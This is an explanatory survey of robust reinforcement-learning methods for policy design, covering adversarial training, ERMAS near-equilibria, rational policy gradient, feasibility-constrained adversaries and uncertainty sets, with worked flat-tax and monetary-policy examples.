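Policies trained against three adversaries did much better than those trained against one on Hopper but only 2% better on Ant, where training against five was no better than training against one. In separate Hopper tests that varied the whole robot's mass and friction, training with one adversary gave a reward 7% lower than ordinary training.

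The clearest evidence of overfitting came from swapping adversaries between training runs. A controller trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, even though they had the same powers. Controllers trained against three adversaries did well against nearly all the adversaries tested. Anyone training a policy designer this way could run the same test with little extra effort by training several adversaries separately and testing the finished policy against each.

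Domain randomization did best on two robots and worst on Half-Cheetah. There the controller concentrated on slippery floors and earned a lower average reward than an ordinary controller, even over the range of mass and friction it had trained on. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the training partly failed to find the policy with the highest average reward. When they changed the range of friction from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomization became the most robust method on that robot. A tax designer trained on random populations might similarly end up with a tax that suits a few of them but does badly on average.

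On Hopper, test results improved as the number of adversaries rose to three, then tended to decline. This may be because the total amount of training was fixed, so each adversary got less of it. Vinitsky and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why populations help. A single adversary that could commit to a random direction at the start of each episode might do as well as a population.

They also suggest that one adversary had worked better for Pinto and colleagues because that team had chosen by hand which parts of the robot it could push. An engineer knows that a hopping robot is vulnerable at the foot, but a tax authority may not know where its policy is weakest, so this approach may be harder to apply to economic policy.

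### Robust training methods in 2026

Researchers usually test a robust method on the kind of disturbance it was built for. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 14 robust methods and six ordinary ones on the same 220 altered versions of simulated tasks, such as walking, driving and opening a door. The robust methods included adversarial training and domain randomization. On a scale where 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is a strong reference performance, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the ordinary ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the most severe, where both groups scored much worse.

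The disturbance a method was designed for poorly predicted which disturbances it handled well. An adversarial method built to withstand distorted observations also did best against distorted actions. Domain randomization, not an adversarial method, did best when the physics changed or the robot's commands took effect late. When several disturbances came at once, as they usually would outside a laboratory, the two strongest methods scored less than half of what they scored without disturbances.

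A controller can also score well on its task while violating a safety constraint. In a test with a robot arm that opens a drawer, a controller trained by domain randomization succeeded about as often as one trained by SPiDR, a method that penalizes uncertain safety outcomes. The SPiDR controller stayed within the limit on strain to the robot's joints in 84% of attempts, while the domain randomization controller never did.

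### Adversarial training in a simulated economy

Trott and colleagues (2021) listed adversarial methods among the techniques that might make their pandemic-policy designer more robust, but did not use them. In *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues (2025) tried several such methods in a macroeconomic simulator with households, firms, a central bank and a government.

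The best policy found by ordinary reinforcement learning became noticeably less effective after small changes to the simulator, which imitated the differences between a model and a real economy. Policies trained adversarially withstood the kinds of change used in training and other kinds too.

The result for unfamiliar changes is more valuable, since a government can't list every way its model is wrong. It agrees with the robot experiments, in which controllers that had faced only added commands coped better with altered friction. However, Agrawal and colleagues simulated even the unfamiliar changes, so their results show only that a policy can withstand errors that someone can program.

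Their ordinary policies were also more fragile than those of Trott and colleagues, which kept most of their advantage in altered simulations without robust training. It may have helped that Trott and colleagues' pandemic policies were simple log-linear formulas. They warned that robustness is harder to guarantee for complex models such as deep neural networks. Levin and colleagues similarly found that simple interest-rate rules transferred between models better than rules with 12 coefficients. A government could therefore try a simpler policy before paying for adversarial training.

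Central banks have taken some interest in this work. Aldo Glielmo of the Bank of Italy, one of the study's four authors, was due to present it at the ECB's *Agent-Based Modelling for Policy (ABM4Policy) workshop* (2025). Other central-bank economists were presenting models of housing markets and bank regulation there.

The same kind of game can also improve the simulator. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue for training a simulator to withstand learners that exploit its errors, as well as to predict accurately. In their game, one player adjusts the simulator while an adversarial policy exposes its weaknesses.

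### Shocks, parameters and choices

An adversary in a simulated economy can control outside shocks, the parameters that describe people, or people's own choices, and each kind of control leads to a very different worst case.

An adversary that controls **shocks** can cause a recession, a bad harvest or a mistake in carrying out the policy, while people keep responding according to their behavioural model. Training against such an adversary may not change the policy the designer learns. Suppose the elasticity is 0.25 and the adversary can destroy up to 10% of income. It always destroys the full 10%, which lowers revenue by a tenth at every tax rate, so the best tax rate is still 0.80, as it would be without the adversary.

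Small shocks also cannot reproduce the effect of a large error about behaviour. At a tax of 0.80, total income is 0.67 if the elasticity is 0.25 and 0.20 if it is 1. A shock would have to destroy 70% of income to have the same effect. Shocks can change the policy only if they can do more damage under some policies than under others.

An adversary that controls **parameters** sets the households' characteristics, and each household then acts in its own interest. In the tax example, the adversary picks an elasticity of 1, and the designer learns the maxmin tax of 0.50. If the programmer allows too wide a range of parameters, the adversary can choose an implausible population, but its households still act in their own interest.

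An adversary that controls **choices** directly sets how much simulated people work, buy or report. It can therefore imitate habits and mistakes that no parameter describes, which seems to make it the most thorough way to search for bad responses. But unless its choices are limited, it produces people who ruin themselves just to make the policy fail.

A household with η = 0 has an elasticity of 1. If units are chosen so that it earns 1 when there is no tax, its utility is its consumption minus h²/2, where h is the hours it works. Under a 50% tax, it is best off working half its untaxed hours. It earns 0.50, pays 0.25 in tax and keeps 0.25. The effort lowers its utility by 0.125, so it is 0.125 better off than if it had not worked. An adversary that sets the household's hours to minimize revenue chooses zero, which reduces revenue by 0.25 but also lowers the household's own utility by 0.125.

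The adversary will do the same at any tax below 100%. It has found the population that stops working under any tax, which made the maxmin rule fail earlier, but this time nobody had to add that population to the uncertainty set.

The problem is worse if the designer maximizes social welfare, because people's utility is then part of what the adversary tries to minimize, and it can lower welfare most directly by harming them. In the example, the adversary would make the household work to exhaustion, since utility falls without limit as hours increase. In Gather-Trade-Build, it could make agents walk back and forth all day, which takes labour and earns nothing.

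In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call it self-sabotage when an agent acts against its own incentives in the underlying game because its training rewards it for something else. Self-sabotage doesn't arise in chess or other zero-sum games, where hurting the opponent is the same as helping oneself. A government and its taxpayers are not in a zero-sum game, because both lose if nobody works.

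Their example is a game in which two players share a reward. One chooses A or B. The other chooses C, which goes well with A, D, which goes well with B, or E, which gives both players −1 whatever the first player does. An adversary in the second role always chooses E, and the first player learns nothing because A and B then earn the same reward. If the adversary may choose only C or D, it plays D against A and C against B. The first player then learns to mix A and B evenly, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5.

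Rewarding the adversary for policy regret, as PAIRED does, doesn't solve the problem once the adversary controls choices. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the adversary can then sabotage the protagonist while cooperating with the antagonist. In the tax example, households could work normally at the antagonist's rate of 0.49 and stop altogether at the protagonist's rate of 0.50. The estimated regret would be large, although the two taxes are practically the same.

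Lauffer and colleagues address this by requiring an adversary's behaviour to be the best response to at least one thing the other player might do. This rules out E, which is never a best response, but it is a weaker safeguard in taxation. Staying at home is the best response to a 100% tax, so a household that never works meets the requirement even if the actual tax is 10%. A useful limit has to compare what people do with what would be best for them under the actual policy.

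Simulated households should still be able to harm their own interests to some extent, because real people give up wages to strike and pay more to boycott a company they dislike. A designer trained only on perfectly self-interested households would be unprepared for a tax revolt. The unrestricted adversary is useless because its households will accept any loss to harm the government even slightly.

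## Keeping worst-case agents close to rational

In *ERMAS*, Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021) proposed limiting adversaries that control people's choices, so that simulated people may damage the designer's policy only if they lose little by doing so. Zhao and colleagues published a revised version of the method in 2023, with new theory and a full table of tax results.

### The worst near-equilibrium

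The cost to an agent is its regret, which in a near-equilibrium never exceeds ε. The designer's problem is to

maximize over p: the lowest W(p, x) over all near-equilibria x under p

Even with ε = 0, this gives some protection, because one tax can have several equilibria and the designer prepares for the worst of them. As ε grows, the adversary can choose from more behaviours, until every behaviour is allowed.

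Take the household whose utility is its consumption minus h²/2. Under a tax t, it is best off working h = 1−t. If it works some other amount, its regret is

(h − (1−t))² / 2

With ε = 0.005, the household can work 0.1 less than its optimum. Under a 50% tax, that cuts its work from 0.50 to 0.40 and the government's revenue from 0.25 to 0.20. The government loses a fifth of its revenue, while the household loses only 4% of its utility. The best tax against such households is 45%, which raises at least 0.2025, whereas every tax raised nothing against the unrestricted adversary. If the households turn out to be perfectly rational, the same 45% tax raises 0.2475, which is 1% less than the best possible.

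A small regret allows a large change in behaviour because utility is nearly flat around the best choice. This is why Zhao and colleagues measure errors by the utility lost. An adversary limited to changing working hours by 5% could not choose the 20% cut, even though that cut barely lowers the household's utility.

In the tax example, the precaution raises the worst-case revenue only from 0.20 to 0.2025. It matters more when a cheap change by people does great damage, as in a game that Zhao and colleagues credit to Samuelson:

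| | People choose L | People choose R |
|---|---|---|
| Policy T | designer 100, people 100 | designer 50, people 99 |
| Policy B | designer 99, people 100 | designer 99, people 99 |

Exactly rational people choose L, so policy T is better than B by one point. If ε is at least 1, people may choose R, and T then yields 50 while B still yields 99. A designer that allows for this chooses B, giving up one point to avoid a possible loss of 49.

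### Which errors the set covers

A simulator's estimates of people's utilities may be wrong. Suppose it assigns 10 to building a house and 9 to resting, and each number may be off by up to 0.5. A real person might value both at 9.5 and decide to rest. By the simulator's numbers, this person has a regret of 1, twice the error. In general, if the simulated utility is never wrong by more than d, a person who exactly maximizes their true utility has a simulated regret of at most 2d.

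People may also optimize imperfectly. If they always come within g of the best they could do, their regret is at most g. When both problems occur, regret can reach 2d + g.

The formula that Zhao and colleagues print doubles g instead of d, and takes the largest of the separate allowances instead of adding them. For the house example, it would give an allowance of 0.5 and miss the person who rests. The argument still works, but ε has to be larger than the formula gives.

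Far-sighted people are harder to cover. A large firm might cut its output for a year to persuade the government to lower its tax, which looks irrational if only this year's profit counts. Zhao and colleagues allow for this by setting ε to U/(1−γ), where U is the highest possible utility and γ is the weight the firm gives next year relative to this one. If utility runs from 0 to 1, regret can't exceed 1 and this allowance is at least 1, so it permits every behaviour. Counting only future payoffs gives a tighter allowance of γ/(1−γ), but that also reaches 1 when γ is 0.5, and a firm that plans several years ahead has a much higher γ.

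### Why the worst equilibrium is hard to find

Because agents affect one another, the search must cover combinations of their actions. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. Earlier researchers had proved that finding the worst equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For some objectives, including social welfare, it is NP-hard even to tell whether a game has any equilibrium worse for the designer than the best one. An ordinary training run may settle on the equilibrium that makes the design look best, and the designer has no efficient general way to check for worse ones.

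These results concern coarse correlated equilibria, a broad class that Zhao and colleagues also use. Agents may coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do through traffic lights. The only requirement is that no agent would gain by ignoring the signal and committing to one action in advance.

The problem becomes manageable in smooth games, where there is a limit to how badly agents can get in one another's way. Let C(x) be the total cost to all agents when they follow a pattern of behaviour x, and let y be any other pattern. Add up the cost that each agent would bear if it alone switched to its part in y. The game is smooth if this sum is never more than

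a·C(y) + b·C(x)

for some constants a and b, with b below 1. In an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so C(x) is at most a·C(y) + b·C(x). Rearranging shows that C(x) is at most a/(1−b) times C(y). The ratio a/(1−b), written ρ and called the robust price of anarchy, therefore limits how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best outcome.

Zhao and colleagues prove that in such games an algorithm can quickly find a near-equilibrium that does at least 1/ρ of the greatest harm any equilibrium could do, less a small error. The game must also stay smooth when every agent's goal is replaced by harming the designer. In a road network where delays rise in proportion to traffic, 1/ρ is 0.4. If the worst equilibrium does 100 units of harm, the algorithm is guaranteed to find a near-equilibrium that does at least about 40, but it may miss worse ones.

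This algorithm is too slow for the tax simulation, so the researchers replaced its core with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also do not show that the simulated economy is smooth. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but it does not guarantee anything about the taxes the method produces.

### How the agents learn to do limited harm

During training, each agent's reward mixes its own utility u with harm to the designer's welfare W:

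(k·u − W) / (1 + k)

The multiplier k sets the balance. With k = 0 the agent cares only about doing harm. With k = 20, the starting value in the tax experiment, its own utility gets 95% of the weight. Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents act under the current policy, and the program records their utility.
2. Copies of the agents practise for a few rounds with only their own utility as the reward. The improvement serves as an estimate of regret.
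3. If an agent's estimated regret is above ε, its k rises and it becomes more self-interested. If the regret is below ε, k falls.
4. The original agents train on the mixed reward.
5. The designer learns, more slowly, from how they behave.

The estimate in step 2 is rough. A copy that practises only briefly may miss the best alternative, which makes the agent look more rational than it is. In the version used for taxes, all the copies practise at once, so the estimate also includes the effect of the other agents' changes.

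Step 3 is the reverse of what both versions of the paper print. To minimize W while keeping regret R within ε, the adversary should minimize

W + k·(R − ε)

so that excess regret counts against it. The papers print a minus sign before k, which would reward the adversary for breaking the limit. They also print an update that lowers k when R exceeds ε. An agent that was already too irrational would then care even less about its own utility. The correct update is

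k ← k + (step size)·(R − ε)

These are probably misprints. In a test on a small grid, Zhao and colleagues found that the agents' regret increased with ε. Under the printed update, a larger ε would raise k and make the agents more selfish, so their regret should have fallen.

The negative values of ε in the results are more puzzling. The robust tax policy is listed with ε = −30, but the regret of an agent that acts independently can't be negative, because it can always keep doing what it already does. If the value is taken literally, no behaviour would meet this limit, so with the correct update the multiplier would keep rising and the agents would turn into ordinary selfish taxpayers.

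Perhaps the sign is reversed, so that −30 means a regret of up to 30. The appendix writes the chosen value as 30, although it comes from a list running from 0 to −40. But the results for another game include both −10 and 50, and the paper treats 50 as the looser limit. The estimates may instead have been negative, because copies that all pursue their own interests at once can leave one another worse off. In either case, the papers do not establish how irrational the simulated taxpayers were allowed to be.

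### Tests on small games

In the grid test, two agents move around a 4-by-4 grid for 500 steps while a planner watches and collects a payoff. The game has one equilibrium, which is bad for the agents and good for the planner. Ordinary training led the agents to it. With a larger ε, they moved away from it and lowered the planner's payoff. No fixed value of k produced the same outcomes, so k had to be adjusted during training.

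Zhao and colleagues also tried domain randomization on a version of this game in which the planner makes a choice, but it gave no meaningful robustness. Even this small game has 2,304 reward values to randomize, and each draw has an effect only after the agents have learned to respond to it.

In a larger test, a designer played 500 rounds with three agents, using randomly generated payoffs. Against the original kind of agent, the designer trained with ε = 50 scored 221 and one trained the ordinary way scored 104. Against agents with a strong incentive to hurt the designer, they scored −53 and −232. The ε = 50 designer did about as well against each kind of agent as designers trained specially for that kind. The scores are noisy, with standard errors of 81 on the 221 and 51 on the 104.

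### The robust tax policy

The main experiment uses the AI Economist's Gather-Trade-Build economy with four agents. The designers in the table's fourth and fifth rows trained on agents with a risk aversion η of 0.23. Zhao and colleagues then tested the resulting taxes on agents with a different η, or with a larger entropy bonus, which makes agents act more randomly. The scores are equality times productivity.

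| Tax policy | Training setting | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | Bonus ×10 | Bonus ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal schedule | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez's formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Ordinary AI Economist | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust policy | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
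| AI Economist trained for that test | 386 | 683 | 543 | 137 | 263 | 135 |

The robust policy helps most at η = 0.27, where the ordinary AI Economist scores 123, far below the 162 achieved with no taxes. The robust policy scores 164, only about as well as having no taxes. Saez's formula, which needs no adversarial training, scores 189.

The paper's abstract reports a 15% gain in welfare, "even when facing previously unseen boundedly rational RL taxpayers". That figure matches the robust policy's gain over no taxes in the training setting (375 against 326), where the taxpayers were familiar. By the same measure, the ordinary AI Economist gained 18% and Saez's formula 17%. With unfamiliar taxpayers, the robust policy's gain over no taxes ranged from 1% to 23%.

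The robust policy is within the standard error of the best result only in the training setting, where the scores are 375 ± 9 and 386 ± 2, although Zhao and colleagues also state that this holds for every type of agent. In the other five tests, the gap to the best policy exceeds the two standard errors combined. The robust policy also doesn't always match the simple taxes, contrary to their claim. It loses to Saez's formula at η = 0.27 and to the federal schedule when the bonus is ten times larger. In the 2021 version, they reported that it beat the ordinary AI Economist even in the training setting, but in the 2023 table it is 3% behind.

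The method looks better when judged by policy regret, the shortfall from the highest score in each column. The robust policy's largest shortfall is 37 points, compared with 51 for the federal schedule, 66 for the ordinary AI Economist and 86 for Saez's formula. In percentage terms, the robust policy has no advantage over Saez's formula, since both fall short by at most about 13%. Both are good compromises, though Saez's formula is simple enough to write on one line.

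The researchers also selected runs in a way that favours the robust method. They used η = 0.27 to choose ε and to pick nine robust models out of 15, so this setting was not really unseen. They did not select among trained models for the other methods. For every method, the scores cover only the best three of nine test runs. Robust training also used 95 processors, compared with 15 for the others.

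In the last row of the table, a designer trained for η = 0.27 scored only 137, although it was tested on exactly the kind of people it had trained for. It must have failed to learn a good tax, and the ordinary AI Economist's low score may have a similar cause. The robust policy's 41-point lead over the ordinary AI Economist may therefore be due partly to better training rather than to its preparation for irrational people.

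### Adversaries that are rational towards someone

Rational policy gradient, a method that Lauffer and colleagues posted in November 2025, enforces their rule that an adversary must best-respond to something the other player might do. It divides the adversary into two programs. The base agent only ever tries to maximize its own reward, but it practises in a private copy of the game with a partner called the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the base agent's lessons will hurt the victim in the real game:

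1. The base agent takes one or more learning steps towards the best response to the manipulator.
2. The updated base agent plays the victim in the real game.
3. The program calculates how different behaviour by the manipulator would have changed those learning steps, and adjusts the manipulator to lower the victim's score.
4. If the victim is learning too, it trains to do better against the base agent.

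No manipulator can teach the base agent an action that is never a best response. The base agent also plays some practice rounds with its real opponents, because it might otherwise do badly simply from not having met them before. After training, the program discards the manipulators.

Lauffer and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. In a cramped kitchen, an agent trained with copies of itself scored 240. A rational adversary cut its score to 4.6 without sabotage. The agent had learned to expect its partner to move clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary moved the other way.

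In the same kitchen, sabotage could look like variety. Two earlier methods looked for different strategies by training agents to do well with their own partners and badly with others. Their agents stood in front of the plate dispenser whenever they met an unfamiliar partner. They scored 240 and 220 with their own partners but only 1.25 and 2 with others, a gap that could be mistaken for very different ways of cooking. The kitchen had hardly any real variety to discover, and when the researchers added the rationality requirement to the first method, its agents scored 240 with everyone. A programmer building varied taxpayers could also mistakenly count populations as different when they only refuse to work under each other's taxes.

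In another game, two agents collect red or green coins and earn a reward of 1 if their colours match when they meet. The researchers trained agents that could not see each other, then attacked them with two kinds of rational adversary, one that minimized the agent's score and one that maximized its regret.

| How the agent trained | Score in training | Score-minimizing attack | Regret-maximizing attack |
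|---|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversary | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational, regret-seeking adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The rational adversaries made the agents much more robust to the regret-maximizing attack, while an ordinary adversary prevented them from learning anything. An unrestricted attacker still reduced every agent's score to zero, because it did not collect coins. Adding manipulators to the search for varied strategies made the search about three times slower, and the calculation in step 3 is so noisy that it needs a lot of data. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the base agents end up truly rational.

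For a tax designer, the manipulator would announce a false tax in the private copy, and households would learn to respond to it. They could then make realistic mistakes, such as misunderstanding a tax or still behaving as they did under last year's rates. But if households can see the tax, the rule restricts them very little, because learning to respond to one false rate does not determine what they do at any other.

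### Excluding scenarios that nobody can win

An adversary can also make training useless by choosing hopeless scenarios, such as the population that stops work under any tax. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a scenario feasible if some policy could reach a chosen score in it. The adversary receives a large penalty whenever it picks an infeasible scenario. They prove that a large enough penalty gives the same equilibrium as removing all the infeasible scenarios beforehand. The programmer doesn't have to know which scenarios are infeasible, because the program trains a separate policy on each one to see what score is possible.

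In their introductory example, a robot must decide whether to search for a bowl that an adversary has hidden in one of three cabinets. One cabinet is locked, and the robot loses points if its search fails. An ordinary adversary always uses the locked cabinet, so the robot learns not to search. An adversary with the penalty chooses the harder of the two open cabinets, so the robot learns to search every time.

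Their first experiment puts a learner on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a hidden goal. The learner loses 1 point for each step and 15 for touching lava. A goal in the lava is infeasible. The ordinary adversary always put the goal there, so the learner jumped straight into the lava to save time. It learned to do the same under domain randomization, because most possible goals were in lava. An adversary that sought regret used mostly feasible goals, but not the mixture that best prepared the learner for the hardest of them. The feasibility method gave the best worst-case score on reachable goals.

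Lanier and colleagues then trained three simulated robots to move while an adversary applied horizontal forces to their bodies, with three feasibility thresholds for each robot. Their method gave robust results in every case, while the ordinary adversary made learning fail. Randomization and regret did well in only some cases. Their method has so far found scenarios by random search, which may not work when a scenario has many parameters. It can also exclude a hard but winnable scenario if the policy that tests it is badly trained.

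In taxation, the threshold can determine the policy. Suppose the uncertainty set contains populations with elasticities of 0.25, 1 and 3, plus one that stops work. The maximum tax revenue from these populations is 0.535, 0.25, 0.105 and 0, respectively. A threshold of 0.1 removes only the population that stops work, and maxmin then gives a tax rate of 0.25. A threshold of 0.2 also removes the population with elasticity 3, which raises the rate to 0.50. A threshold of 0.3 leaves only the population with elasticity 0.25, and the rate becomes 0.80.

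Lanier and colleagues expect the threshold to come from the task, such as the lowest score that counts as delivering an item. A tax authority has no such minimum. If it excludes very elastic taxpayers because they would bring in little revenue, it ignores people who may exist and who would pay almost nothing under a tax of 0.80.

### Cheap errors and likely errors

One limit depends on how much worse off a behaviour leaves the person, another on whether the behaviour would be sensible under some other policy, and the third on whether the designer could still succeed. The table applies all three to four kinds of household in the flat-tax example, with ε = 0.005 and a revenue threshold of 0.20.

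| Household | Regret at a 50% tax | Within ε? | Would its hours be best under some tax? | Can some tax raise 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works 0.1 less than is best | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| Believes the rate is halfway between the true rate and 100% | 0.031 | no | yes | no |
| Never works | 0.125 | no | yes | no |
| Works 2 units whatever the tax | 1.125 | no | no | yes |

The household that overestimates the tax is making an ordinary human mistake. At a rate of 50% it thinks it is paying 75%, so it works half as much as it should and the government gets half the revenue. Its regret is six times the allowance, so a designer trained on near-equilibria would never be trained on this household. Errors like this can persist even though they hurt the household, because it doesn't know it is making them.

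Raising ε to 0.031 would admit this household, but it would also admit every other behaviour within that limit. The adversary could then cut work by 0.25 at any tax, and the designer would lower its rate to 0.375. That rate would be worse for the people the larger ε was meant to cover, those who overestimate rates in this way. The best tax for them is still 0.50, because they work half as much as rational people at every rate.

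Near-equilibria also include behaviour that is very unlikely, even though each agent loses little by it. Suppose that each of 1,000 households works 0.1 too much or too little under the 50% tax, at random. Their errors mostly cancel out, so revenue typically changes by less than 1%. If the adversary instead makes all of them work 0.1 too little, revenue falls by 20%. Each household loses very little in both cases, but the second would require something like an organized protest. Regret is also summed over the whole run, so an agent may behave sensibly for nine years and incur all of its permitted regret in the tenth.

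There is still a good argument for guarding first against mistakes that barely reduce people's payoffs, because people have little reason to notice or correct them. A policy that collapses when people make such a mistake, like policy T in Samuelson's game, is a bad policy. Searching for the worst case under a limit on regret finds this weakness without anyone having to describe the mistake in advance.

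A designer can find the same weakness by predicting one noisy response instead of searching for the worst. In Samuelson's game, people with a precision of 1 choose L 73% of the time, so T yields 87 on average and B is clearly better. With a precision of 5, T yields 99.7 and the designer goes back to T. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy agents that are also averse to risk. Their game has a single equilibrium, which changes only slightly when the estimated payoffs are slightly wrong, so the designer would not have to search for the worst of many. In the paper's tests, agents trained this way were competitive when playing with copies of themselves, and did much better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to reach an exact equilibrium. But noise and risk aversion would not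 produce a population that shares one mistaken belief about its taxes.

Such a belief has to go into the behavioural model itself. If the simulated household calculates its utility from the rate it believes it pays, its reduced hours become its best response, and a small ε can cover minor departures from that response. Modelling beliefs this way requires evidence about which mistakes people make. Researchers have tested a related limit on human players, and Zhao and colleagues suggest building future uncertainty sets from historical data or knowledge of the field.

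## How large the set of possible behaviours should be

Every robust method requires someone to choose how large the set of possible behaviours is, for example by setting the regret ε allowed to simulated taxpayers, the force an adversary may use on a robot, or the range of elasticities in the tax example. Suppose the government is sure that the elasticity is at least 0.25 and applies the maxmin rule to every value from 0.25 up to some limit. The worst case is always the highest elasticity, so the upper limit alone determines the tax.

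| Highest elasticity in the set | Tax rate | Revenue if e = 0.25 | Revenue if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.535 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.420 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.233 | 0.188 |

If the true elasticity is 1, a set that stops at 0.25 excludes it, and the government loses more than a third of the possible revenue. A set that reaches 3 includes the true value, but the government still loses a quarter because the designer sets the tax for a population that doesn't exist. If the true elasticity is 0.25, the government loses more than half with the larger set.

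### Boxes, balls and sets that fit the data

A box gives each parameter its own range, such as an elasticity between 0.25 and 1. It is easy to explain, but it covers only errors in parameters the model already has. The worst case also often lies at a corner, where every parameter is extreme at once, and maxmin treats that corner like any other point, however unlikely it is. If ten independent parameters each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper limits, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten trillion.

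A ball contains every model within a certain distance of the nominal model, whatever form the difference takes, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible errors. But the adversary can use the whole permitted distance on the most damaging error, even if economists have good reasons to think that error unlikely.

A set that fits the data contains the models that could plausibly have produced past observations. One example is the confidence ellipsoid, which contains the combinations of parameters that the data support. The data might be consistent with a strong effect that soon reverses or a weak effect that lasts, but not with a strong effect that lasts. A box, which bounds each parameter separately, would include all three, while an ellipsoid can exclude the strong, lasting effect.

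These sets can also be combined. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) starts with a list of models that have an economic rationale and surrounds them with a "protective belt" of models that have none. A parameter controls how much the decision maker fears that every model on the list is wrong. In the tax example, the list might contain elasticities of 0.25 and 1, and the belt would contain small unexplained departures from each. (The near-equilibrium sets in *ERMAS* instead limit how much utility people lose by their behaviour.)

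### Relative entropy and the chance of confusing two models

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, measure how far a rival model m is from the nominal model m₀ by its relative entropy:

D(m, m₀) = Σ m(x) · log(m(x) / m₀(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. The ratio compares how likely an outcome is under the two models, and D is the average log of this ratio when the rival model is true. D is zero if the models agree and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

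A designer can allow the adversary any model with D below a fixed limit, which gives a ball. Or it can allow every model but charge the adversary for distance:

maximize over p: the lowest value of W(p, m) + κ·D(m, m₀) over all m

Here κ is the penalty on distance from the nominal model. If κ is infinite, the designer trusts the nominal model, and a lower κ gives more protection against errors in it.

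Suppose a risky policy yields welfare of 100 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise, while a safe policy always yields 80. The risky policy is better under the nominal model, with an average of 90. With κ = 200, the adversary raises the chance of failure from 10% to 15%, and the risky policy scores 87, including the charge, so the designer still chooses it. With κ = 50, the adversary raises the chance of failure to 45%, the score drops to 75, and the designer switches to the safe policy.

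Few policymakers could say whether their κ should be 50 or 200. Hansen and Sargent therefore translate κ into a detection error probability. If a statistician receives n observations from one of two equally likely models and picks the model under which those observations are more probable, the detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 50% if the models are identical and approaches zero as they become easier to distinguish.

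For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, and means that differ by d, the relative entropy is d²/(2s²) per observation, and

detection error probability = Φ(−√n · d / (2s))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose that each past tax reform gives one estimate of the elasticity, which is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.5. The nominal elasticity is 0.25. The table shows how often the statistician would confuse it with 1, and how large a set the government gets if it includes every elasticity that it would confuse with 0.25 at least 20% of the time.

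| Past reforms | Chance of confusing 0.25 with 1 | Highest elasticity in the set | Maxmin tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.09 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 64 | one in a billion | 0.36 | 0.74 |

Quadrupling the data halves the distance from the nominal elasticity to the edge of the set. With 16 reforms, lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% raises the highest elasticity in the set from 0.46 to 0.57 and cuts the tax from 0.68 to 0.64.

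Hansen and Sargent applied the method to Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy. They found that, for one setting of κ, a statistician with 147 observations would choose wrongly between Ball's model and the worst-case model 25% of the time. They consider it reasonable for a central bank to guard against a model this hard to rule out. *Sovereign Default Risk and Uncertainty Premia* (2015), which studies lending to governments that may not repay, uses only 74 observations and accepts any error probability of at least 20%.

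These thresholds are conventions. They measure how hard a rival model is to rule out, but not how much harm would result if it were correct or how much it would cost the government to prepare for it. A government might sensibly guard against a model with a 5% error probability if the precaution costs almost nothing.

Hansen and Sargent's calculation also depends on the decision being made, because it compares the nominal model with the worst case for that decision. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) uses the same kind of probability but sets the size of the neighbourhood without tailoring it to a given estimator, which makes it easier to compare how well different methods cope with the same amount of error.

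A further limitation of relative entropy is that it is infinite if the rival model allows something that the nominal model treats as impossible, so no ball, however large, contains such a rival. For example, if simulated taxpayers cannot hide income, every ball excludes populations that hide it.

### Building the set from a model's own errors

In *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, Onatski and Williams (2003) showed how a policy designed to withstand errors of any form can fail because of a small error of a specific form. Their nominal model was Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking US model, in which gradual interest-rate rules had caused instability.

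They first designed a rule to withstand extremely large errors, limited only in total size. It raises the interest rate by 3.10 points for each point of inflation and 1.41 for each point of the output gap. They then re-estimated the model with a few extra lags, so that output and interest rates could have delayed effects. Their rule made the economy unstable for some parameters inside a 20% confidence ellipsoid, a small region around the best estimates. A version of John Taylor's 1993 rule, with responses of 1.5 and 0.5, kept the economy stable throughout a 60% ellipsoid.

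The robust rule failed because the interest rate had a larger immediate effect on output than in the original model. In the original model, a one-point rise in the real interest rate lowers the output gap by 0.10 points in the next quarter. In the model that broke the rule, the immediate effect is 0.51 points, most of which later reverses. The more sharply a bank moves its rate, the larger the errors caused by a mistake about this effect. The ball limited the total size of the errors without relating them to the bank's actions.

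Onatski and Williams's alternative, model error modelling, uses data to find out how a model goes wrong:

1. Run the nominal model on past data and record its errors.
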